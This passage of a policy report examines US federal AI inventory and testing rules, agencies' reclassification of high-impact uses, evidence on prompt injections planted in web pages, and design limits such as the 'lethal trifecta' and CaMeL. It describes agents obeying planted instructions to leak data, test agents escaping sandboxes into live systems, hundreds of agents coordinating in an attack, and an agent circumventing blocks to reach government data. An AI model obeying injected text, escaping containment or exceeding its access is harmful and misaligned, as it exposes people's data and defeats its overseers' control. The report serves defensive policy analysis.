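Under M-25-21, "pre-deployment testing" means testing expected performance. Agencies must prepare tests and plans for reducing risk that "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and must identify the expected benefits. OMB does not mention attackers in this requirement. An agency without access to a system's code or model can query the service and observe its outputs, or send evaluation data to the vendor and receive the results. A tester could use either method to deliver a planted instruction, but an agency that sent only ordinary enquiries would also meet the requirement.

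Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB lists adversarial manipulation among the factors that can create risk, and gives the example of someone who causes an AI system to misclassify an input. But its definition of risk leaves out the privacy, security and confidentiality of data "used as inputs to AI models". A record that the customer-service agent looks up is such an input, so an agency could treat data extraction as a matter for its other security rules. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (March 2026) includes a warning from a panel of experts that the use of AI may reveal sensitive information in raw data.

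Those other rules require each information system to have a separate authorisation to operate, based on NIST's catalogue of controls. NIST uses its own impact levels and calls for penetration testing by default only at the highest. The customer-service agent could be high-impact under OMB's definition but moderate-impact under NIST's, in which case neither process would automatically lead to adversarial testing.

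M-25-21 also applies only to the functions of a system that depend on AI. A test limited to those functions would have missed the gaps in ordinary web software that EchoLeak exploited.

An agency could still reasonably expect hostile email in real-world use and include it in the test. OMB also requires monitoring after deployment for harm to the security of AI functions, and recommends that buyers check whether vendors have trained their systems on the test data. That check would help with fixed attack lists, which vendors can train their systems to pass. But none of this requires an agency to test with planted instructions before release.

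### What an entry contains

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the inventory's fields. The table compares them with what a tester would need to know about the customer-service agent.

| What a tester needs | What the federal inventory asks for |
|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | A contact address, and the problem the AI is meant to solve |
| Model and version | The vendor's name, but no version |
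| Standing instructions | Nothing |
| Tools | A description of the system's outputs |
| Identity and permissions | Whether the system has an authorisation to operate |
| Data within reach | Whether the use involves personal information, and what data went into training and evaluation |
| Sources of untrusted content | Nothing |
| Last test and what it covered | A multiple-choice answer on whether pre-deployment testing took place |

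Agencies have to answer the inventory's question about testing only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. A "yes" is no more informative than any other "tested" field without details.

Agencies can also report some common uses once for the whole agency, such as sorting incoming email, drafting communications and searching agency information. The customer-service agent does something close to all three, so an agency might split its description between these categories and never give it its own entry. OMB tries to prevent this by requiring an individual entry for any high-impact use and telling agencies to include a use when in doubt.

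### Gaps in the 2025 records

The 2025 inventory, which excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 are high-impact. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that more than 85% of the inventory's deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

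That figure measures how completely agencies reported their uses, so a single blank field makes a use count as incomplete even if the agency tested the system thoroughly. Brookings published on 15 April, so its data may not include every record that agencies completed around the deadline.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a little-known website's tabulation of OMB's file, includes a count for testing alone. It lists pre-deployment testing as established for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses, in progress for 82 and not stated for 318. The 318 include planned, piloted and retired uses, for which agencies did not have to answer, so this count neither confirms nor contradicts the Brookings figure.

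ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), all of which help select the agency's work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality tests. Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use, so at least some of the tests were probably done but not recorded. Without records, though, the auditors could not confirm what the staff had checked, and an official deciding whether to accept the risk could not have either. Even complete records would not have shown how the systems behaved under attack, because the tests concerned data quality.

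### How many uses there are

NASA reported 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the increase to more comprehensive reporting and said the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much. The new entries included research projects that NASA had previously left out. Across the government, the total rose by 69%, from 2,133 to 3,611. Excluding NASA, it rose by 51%.

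Other published figures disagree about both years. GovExec reported a 105% increase, from 1,757 uses, and counted 56 agencies in 2025, where Brookings counted 41. The base of 1,757 seems to be an early count. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* gave the same number before the departments of Justice, Education and Transportation had published their 2024 lists. Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, combined the two versions by reporting that the total had more than doubled from a base of 2,133. The gap between 41 and 56 agencies is harder to explain, though it may come from agencies that submitted something to OMB but had no individual uses to list.

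The total also includes uses that are not in operation. In the AI Analytics tabulation, 1,040 uses are deployed and 440 are pilots, while 1,479 are still in development or procurement and 314 have been withdrawn from use. The rest have no stage listed. An estimate of how many federal AI systems an attacker could reach today would start from about 1,500, the deployed and pilot uses combined, rather than 3,611, and then add whatever the inventory omits.

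It is also hard to follow one system from year to year. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its 2025 list without unique identifiers, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. If an agency renames a system and changes its description, a reader can't tell whether the entry is new or an old one that has lost its high-impact label.

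### After the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. Their responses ranged from complete records to no reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

VA, which has nearly half of all high-impact uses, did the most. It filled in the nine safeguard fields for all 90 it had deployed, and it retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. This suggests the duty changed what agencies did, since both departments gave up systems they would otherwise have kept.

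Agencies can fill in an inventory field about a safeguard before the safeguard is complete. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring procedures as still in progress and showed no finished independent review. The State Department had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

Other agencies also removed the high-impact label, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which reclassified a records-management system. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ended the duty to test them. These were Copilot for Microsoft 365, in which researchers found the EchoLeak vulnerability, and Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build their own agents.

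Transportation, Commerce, Justice, HHS and DHS had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update by the time of its report. DHS published its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) examined it entry by entry. Most of DHS's high-impact uses now had safeguard information, but several others previously classified as high-impact had either lost that classification or been removed from the inventory.

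| DHS system | Change in July 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile identity tool for travellers | Lost the high-impact label, and DHS erased its safeguard fields | None |
| Search tool for visa records | Lost the label | Outputs are not a principal basis for any decision |
| Licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025 | Moved back to pilot, and DHS erased its safeguard fields | None |
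| AskTSA, which sorted and summarised passengers' queries | Deleted from the inventory | None |
| TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool | Gained the label | None, but DHS described its safeguards |

AskTSA is the closest of these to the customer-service agent. It had been in use since December 2024 and helped human staff deal with messages from the public. DHS may have stopped using it or decided that it belonged in the collective report. The public can't tell which, so it can't tell whether an attacker can still send AskTSA a message.

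### Two readings of reclassification

Critics suspect that agencies remove the high-impact label to avoid the work that comes with it, but a system can also lose the label because the definition has narrowed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 kept their risk label, 32 lost it and eight gained one. Most agencies therefore did not use the change of administration to clear their lists. Brookings also reports that the 2024 rules covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. That test is broader than the later one, which covers uses that serve as a principal basis, so some systems could lose the label without any change in the agency's attitude.

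Energy's decision also has a plausible innocent explanation. Copilot Studio is a tool for building agents, and the harm an agent could do depends on what it is built to do. Labelling the whole platform high-impact would impose the same duties on a lunch-menu assistant as on an agent that screens job applicants. FedScoop reported that Energy had set up a High-Impact AI Working Group, which suggests that the department took classification seriously. But this explanation holds only if each consequential agent built on the platform gets its own inventory entry and its own test. Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

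The argument that agencies are evading the testing duty starts with how they read the definition of high-impact AI. More than half of the 32 downgrades in the Brookings sample rested on the claim that the system was not "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB wrote "a principal basis", so a decision can have several, and both the AI and an official's judgement may be among them. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision.

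When agencies publish reasons for classifying a system as not high-impact, they tend to describe its output narrowly. DHS found that ELITE, a lead-generation tool from the software company Palantir, was not high-impact because it produced only "normalized address data", according to FedScoop, but an address can determine which homes officers visit. In 2024, HHS listed a system for handling reports about the safety of migrant children as a tool that recommended which reports to deal with first. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes a very similar 2025 entry that covers only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. HHS may have removed the ranking function, which could justify the lower classification, or it may have removed only the mention of it.

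In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, adopted a version of the same argument. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports its advice that most AI used to evaluate applicants is not high-impact. In OPM's view, an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's result provides the justification for the decision. That is fair if the official really does the review, but an official with 2,000 applications and one afternoon may simply accept the AI's ranking. Staff cuts make this more likely. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of the cuts.

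The rules also make relabelling a use as not high-impact the easiest way to avoid the safeguards. The agency has to document that decision once, and all the safeguards become optional. An agency with a waiver, by contrast, must report it to OMB within 30 days, recertify it annually and still apply the other safeguards. The inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. FedScoop found few waivers in use and described only one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived independent review of the tool, but did not need a waiver because it had not classed the tool as high-impact.

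Neither reading fits every case. Most of the 32 downgrades between years look like disagreements over a vague definition. The changes made around the deadline deserve more suspicion, particularly where DHS deleted safeguard information without giving a reason. An agency that had honestly concluded a system was less risky would have no need to erase the record of its safeguards. Readers could tell the two kinds of change apart if agencies recorded in each entry what had changed in the system's function, access or role in decisions. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to draw the line at whether AI is part of a decision at all.

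Outside review can also correct a classification. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general called for better classification of such uses in September 2026.

### Agents in the federal inventory

The 2025 inventory appears to be the latest. Its form includes a multiple-choice field, "AI Classification", where agencies can identify agents. HHS listed several agentic uses in 2025, according to FedScoop, whereas the whole government had listed only a handful the year before.

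One entry describes a pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It cites an internal study in which 94% of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports. This is useful evidence that the tool produces good reports, but not that it would resist an attack like ShadowLeak, which exploited the same tool.

Agencies have since begun using agents for work much like that of the customer-service agent. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that VA uses them to help collect patient information at its virtual contact centre, and that the IRS uses agents from the software company Salesforce to process customer requests. Salesforce said the IRS agents will not pay out money or make final decisions. That restriction limits one kind of harm, but agencies also cite such restrictions to keep systems out of the high-impact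 class. An agent that makes no final decisions can still read a taxpayer's file and send it to the wrong person.

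## Whether testing before release should be required

None of the laws described so far clearly requires the customer-service company to attack its own agent before releasing it. US federal agencies must test their high-impact AI, but they can do so with ordinary enquiries. A government could require every company that deploys an agent to run adversarial tests first and keep the results. The case for such a requirement depends on how much harm the tests would prevent, what they would cost, and whether other measures would work as well.

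### The case for a requirement

Flaws do less damage if testers find them while an agent has access only to invented data. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token but read the whole file containing it, including live passwords. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. No attacker took part. After a leak like this, the company has to replace every exposed password and find out whether anyone used them. A trial with false passwords could have revealed the problem in the first session, and no passwords would have needed replacing. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose monitoring product found the leak, so it is weak evidence of how common such leaks are.

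Buyers also have few ways to check developers' claims. Most developers in the AI Agent Index disclosed no results of internal safety tests, and Help Net Security reported that thousands of claimed successful test attacks may be a few techniques reworded many times. A testing requirement would help buyers only if vendors also had to disclose what their testers tried and how often it worked. Otherwise, vendors could advertise that they had met the requirement without disclosing any results.

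People outside the company bear part of the harm from a successful attack. Suppose a test and the resulting repairs cost $30,000 and reduce the expected number of successful attacks over the agent's lifetime by 0.5. Each successful attack costs the company $40,000 and its customers $60,000. Testing would then save the company $20,000 on average, which is less than it costs. Counting the customers' losses as well, it would save $50,000, so the test is worth doing. A requirement would make the company run a test that it would otherwise skip.

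### Attacks outside the laboratory

This argument assumes that someone will attack the agent. In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections on public web pages. Its researchers searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for phrases such as "if you are an AI". They used the company's Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, then checked the results by hand.

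Most of the planted text was fairly harmless. Some site owners were playing pranks, while others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business or leave their pages alone. A few injections were designed to steal data, and others to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. These mostly looked like experiments by individuals, and the researchers saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

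Google did not publish the number of pages behind that percentage, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The study counted planted text, which is good evidence that people are trying these attacks but does not show that any agent obeyed or that anyone lost data or money.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl and found confirmed injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. Site operators had written about four fifths of these injections. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections, and the most common template was an instruction for the reader's AI to return random numbers.

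In 5,200 trials, the same researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections and measured whether the models obeyed them. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. If the customer-service company can choose between plain and formatted emails, it should therefore test its agent with both. But these models were only writing summaries, so the rates do not show how often an agent with tools would send someone's record to a stranger.

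Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. If real attackers were this repetitive, testing against a short, fixed list would cover most attacks, and a legal requirement could be cheap to meet. However, both teams found their injections by searching for known phrases. Such a search misses unusual wording and would miss planted false data, which contains no instruction. A web archive also doesn't contain private email, which an attacker would use against the customer-service agent.

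Other evidence of damage is similarly thin. *Fooling AI Agents*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve its advertisement. The researchers knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed reviewer. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way, which shows intent but not losses.

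The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none, because a successful attack can look like ordinary work in the logs. For now, the case for requiring tests before release rests on how often agents fail in tests and how much data they can reach. A count of real thefts would make that case much stronger.

### Whether a pass gives false assurance

Attackers change their methods, and CAISI's experiment showed that newly written attacks can work much better than old ones. A company that passes a required test might still become less careful, or remove a human approval step it would otherwise have kept.

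Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, cites surveys in which 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had shipped an agent or AI feature within the past year that passed testing and later failed in use. In the October survey, the figure was 42%, and about half of those failures reached customers, which amounts to roughly one in five of the companies that test. These figures include ordinary errors as well as attacks. Without a comparison with companies that do not test, they cannot show how many failures the tests prevented.

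A failed test is much better evidence than a passed one. The three successful attacks on the customer-service agent revealed a weakness in how it handles delivery notes, and new kinds of attack won't change that finding. Testing is useful mainly for finding and repairing such weaknesses, so it is useful even if a pass can't be trusted.

A legal requirement could make testing less useful, because a company that tests only to satisfy the law has a reason to choose an easy test. A certificate would hide how easy the test was. If regulators instead ask for the types of attack, the number of attempts and the number of successes in each scenario, anyone who reads the report can see that the test was weak. False assurance is therefore a serious objection to certificates, but a much weaker objection to requiring companies to test and report the results.

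### Results that expire

Kota recommends repeating a test for leaked data after any change to the model, the searchable index of documents, the way documents enter the system, the access rules, the software that displays answers or the policy for citing sources. The last two are easy to overlook, but EchoLeak depended on both, because the browser loaded an image and Copilot did not cite the source email.

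An annual testing requirement would miss most of these changes. If the company revises its agent every month, it runs untested versions for eleven months of each year. Requiring a test whenever the agent changes would work better, and repeat tests cost less than the first because the company can reuse its test copy, false records and scoring program.

But a deployer cannot retest after a change it does not know about, so the law would also have to make vendors announce changes to their models and, ideally, keep the old version running until customers had tested the new one. A company might also delay a security fix if every change required a full test first. Regulators could avoid this by letting urgent fixes go live immediately, provided they are tested within days.

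### Small companies and low-risk agents

Public evidence on the cost of testing is poor. Help Net Security's *Vijil DART tests AI agents for security flaws and policy violations* (2026) reports Vijil's claim that its product saves "tens of thousands of dollars" compared with alternatives such as manual red teaming. Vijil sells automated testing software, so it has an interest in making manual work sound expensive. The announcement also cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that an average large global company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. If each test cost $20,000, testing them all once would cost $3 billion. Even if the forecast is ten times too high, no company would pay specialists to attack every agent.

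Thorough testing of some agents would not be worth the cost, even to society as a whole. Suppose an agent with no access to private data reads suppliers' emails and posts the lunch menu to an internal page. If five attacks a month succeed and each wastes $50 of staff time, the loss is $250 a month. A $30,000 test that prevented every attack would take ten years to pay for itself.

Required testing would burden small companies more, because building a test copy and 30 scenarios costs about as much for a company with 500 customers as for one with 500,000. Exempting companies by size would still be a mistake, since a small clinic's agent can expose medical records just as a hospital's can. It would make more sense to base the requirement on what the agent can reach and do. Vendors could also test common configurations once for thousands of small companies, so that each company would only have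 to check its own permissions and data.

This approach depends on an accurate inventory, because an error in an agent's listed permissions could exempt a dangerous one.

### Harm caused by the tests

In 2026, several AI agents reached real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged messages and that about 700 then took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

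Other cases had a simpler cause. According to the law firm Sibenco, incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all arose in the test environment of one outside company, Irregular. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that the environment in the OpenAI case had internet access, although the model had been told it did not. The test's fictional target also shared its name with a real website, which the model attacked. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases of models reaching real systems, about one in 47,000. At least two of the affected organisations had not noticed.

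Testers therefore have to enforce isolation in the network, not in the agent's instructions. Before a test begins, they should try to contact an outside server from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Invented companies and customers should have web and email addresses that nobody can own, such as those ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for this purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, adds that testers should use short-lived credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown. They also need to record the exact configuration of each run. SC Media points out that if someone discovers a fault months later, the tester can then work out which clients it affected.

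All these incidents involved agents with tools for attacking computers, some with their usual safeguards reduced. The customer-service agent has no such tools, and its test copy cannot deliver email. The risk of harm is a strong reason not to require hacking tests from companies that cannot contain them, but it does little to justify exempting an email agent from testing.

A general requirement to test agents before release would lead thousands of companies without security staff to rely on outside testers. A single tester's mistake could then affect many clients at once, as Irregular's did. A law that requires testing should therefore also set minimum standards for test environments.

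### Limiting what the agent can do

A company can assume that an agent will sometimes obey planted text and limit the damage, instead of measuring how often this happens. It can start with what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker cannot steal data through an agent that lacks any one of these. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, bars any agent from having all three at once. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such restrictions can make agents less useful.

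CaMeL goes further by separating planning from untrusted data. It turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each step against a security policy. For the customer-service agent, the program might open the email, extract the question, look up the sender's record, and reply to the sender. CaMeL would set these steps before any model read the email. An instruction planted in the email could distort the extracted question, but it could not add a step that looked up someone else's record.

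The drawback is that customers' emails often determine what needs doing. An email might ask the company to merge two orders, change the address on one and cancel the other, and a plan written in advance would not cover that. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the strictest version of CaMeL stopped every false-data attack but completed little more than a third of ordinary tasks.

| Limit on the customer-service agent | What the company gives up | What it still has to test |
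|---|---|---|
| No access to customer records | Answers about particular orders | Whether the agent can reach records another way |
| Email only from approved senders | Service to most customers | Whether attackers can forge an approved address |
| Staff send every reply | Much of the time saved | Whether staff notice wrongful disclosures, and whether drafts can leak data through images |
| Lookups limited to the sender's own record | Help for people who write from a different address | Whether the database enforces the limit, and whether attackers can impersonate a customer |
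| CaMeL | Tasks whose steps depend on the email | Whether false data can change the result, and whether the software tracks data correctly |

The first three limits apply the Rule of Two, and each makes the agent much less useful. Restricting lookups would reduce its usefulness far less. The agent would still have all three elements of the trifecta, but a hijacker could obtain only the record of the person whose email the agent was answering.

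Limits on what an agent can do can replace some tests. If the database blocks every request for another customer's record, the company does not need to know how often the model requests one. The block also covers attacks nobody has thought of, whereas testing the model with 300 attacks that all failed would only show that the average success rate is probably below 1%.

But someone has to check that the limit works. SC Media's *Risk advisory* warns that a model may refuse a forbidden request that the system around it would have allowed. A tester who saw only the refusal would think the limit worked. The advisory recommends trying to retrieve forbidden documents and confirming that the system blocks them before they reach the model. At the customer-service company, a tester could start a session for customer A under the agent's own account and query the database directly for customer B's record.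 This test takes minutes, involves no language model, and can run automatically before every release.

The check has to cover every route to the data. TechRadar reports another case in which a company's official connection blocked an AI assistant from certain internal pages. An employee asked whether a newly created access token would provide another way in, and it did. Software errors can also weaken a limit, as Choi and colleagues found when CaMeL failed to keep track of where some data came from.

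If a company limits what an agent can do, it can put less effort into estimating how often attacks on the model succeed and more into checking whether the limits can be bypassed. It still needs to attack the model to test for harm the agent can do within those limits, such as sending a customer false information or, if it is given a refund tool, paying out money.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch attacks that testers did not anticipate, and it produces the data on attack frequency that companies lack when they set thresholds. It works best when harm builds up over time. If an attacker sends the agent one email a minute and obtains one customer record each time, an alarm that stops the agent within an hour limits the theft to about 60 records instead of thousands, but it does not protect the customers whose records were taken before the agent stopped.

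Detection can also take much longer than an hour. The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) quotes a security executive on an agent that got around blocks while doing research and reached Australian government data without authorisation. No one noticed for months. The Frontier Model Forum warns that existing monitoring methods may not suit agents that run long tasks without people, and that closer monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. At the customer-service company, closer monitoring could mean that more staff read customers' emails.

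The company should also test its monitoring, for example by planting a false record, having a tester obtain it, and checking whether this triggers an alert. It should also check that the agent stops when told to. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders agents to stop and confirms that they are inactive and can no longer use its systems. Agents that work together need to take part in the same drill.

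### Liability for harm

If companies had to compensate people harmed by their agents, they could choose the cheapest effective precaution. A company might restrict its agent's database access instead of paying for tests, and the owner of the lunch-menu agent would not have to do anything. Regulators can also impose remedies other than fines. Kota describes how the US Federal Trade Commission accused the photo company Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The resulting order required Everalbum to delete both the affected data and the models built from it.

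Compensation only works if victims discover the leak and can prove where it came from. In the earlier example, a test costs $30,000 and prevents half a successful attack on average. Suppose the company must pay customers their full $60,000 loss, but customers trace only one leak in five. The company then expects to pay $12,000 per leak. This raises its average saving from testing to $26,000, which is still less than the test costs. Testing pays for itself only if customers trace at least one leak in three.

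It may also be unclear who is responsible when the vendor's model followed the attacker's instructions but the deployer gave it access to every record. Small companies may be unable to pay for the damage from a large leak. A company might also avoid thorough tests if a customer's lawyer could later use the results as proof that it knew about a flaw. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies from liability for flaws they find and promptly fix, while still holding them responsible for flaws they ignore.

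Liability and a testing requirement can support each other. Dated test records would help a careful company defend itself and help a court identify a careless one.

### Three positions

Bousetouane would block the release of any agent that lacks the required evidence, a position closest to the view that organisations should test every agent. Homeland Security Newswire similarly argues that organisations should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop.

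The case for requiring tests of every agent before release would be stronger if cheap automated attacks found most of the weaknesses that specialists find, because the cost of testing low-risk agents would then matter less. Evidence that organisations often misjudge which agents are dangerous would also support it. The US inventory gives some cause for concern, since agencies can avoid required testing by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Frequent changes to permissions would strengthen the case further, because an agent classed as harmless in January might be able to read customer records by June.

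Most government policy instead bases requirements on access and consequences. The White House requires tests only for high-impact uses, and the EU reserves its strictest rules for high-risk systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that joint guidance from six cyber agencies recommends human approval where mistakes would be serious, such as deleting critical records. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

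Australia may soon add a requirement based on model capability. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced plans to make developers of the most advanced models allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly, with significant penalties if they don't comply. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover or when it would begin. As announced, the duties would fall on frontier AI companies, so the customer-service company would probably not have to test an agent it built on one of their models.

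Basing testing requirements on an agent's access and the possible consequences of its actions makes most sense if a few agents can cause most of the harm and organisations can reliably identify them. Regulators could check this by comparing incident reports with the class each agent was in before the incident. If many serious leaks came from agents in the lowest class, the case for testing every agent would be stronger.

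Willison, Meta and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre put more weight on design limits, which restrict what a hijacked agent can do, than on testing, though none of them argues that tests are useless. The Frontier Model Forum supports limits that planted text cannot override and also calls for better adversarial testing.

This position depends on whether agents remain useful under the limits and whether the limits stop attackers in practice. It would gain support if adaptive attackers kept defeating newly trained models while database permissions and similar controls stopped the resulting thefts. It would lose support if most useful agents needed broad access to private data, or if investigations repeatedly found that attackers had got around the limits. A company can begin to assess whether its own agents would remain useful by using its inventory to count those that have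 all three elements of the lethal trifecta, then asking their owners how many could work without one.
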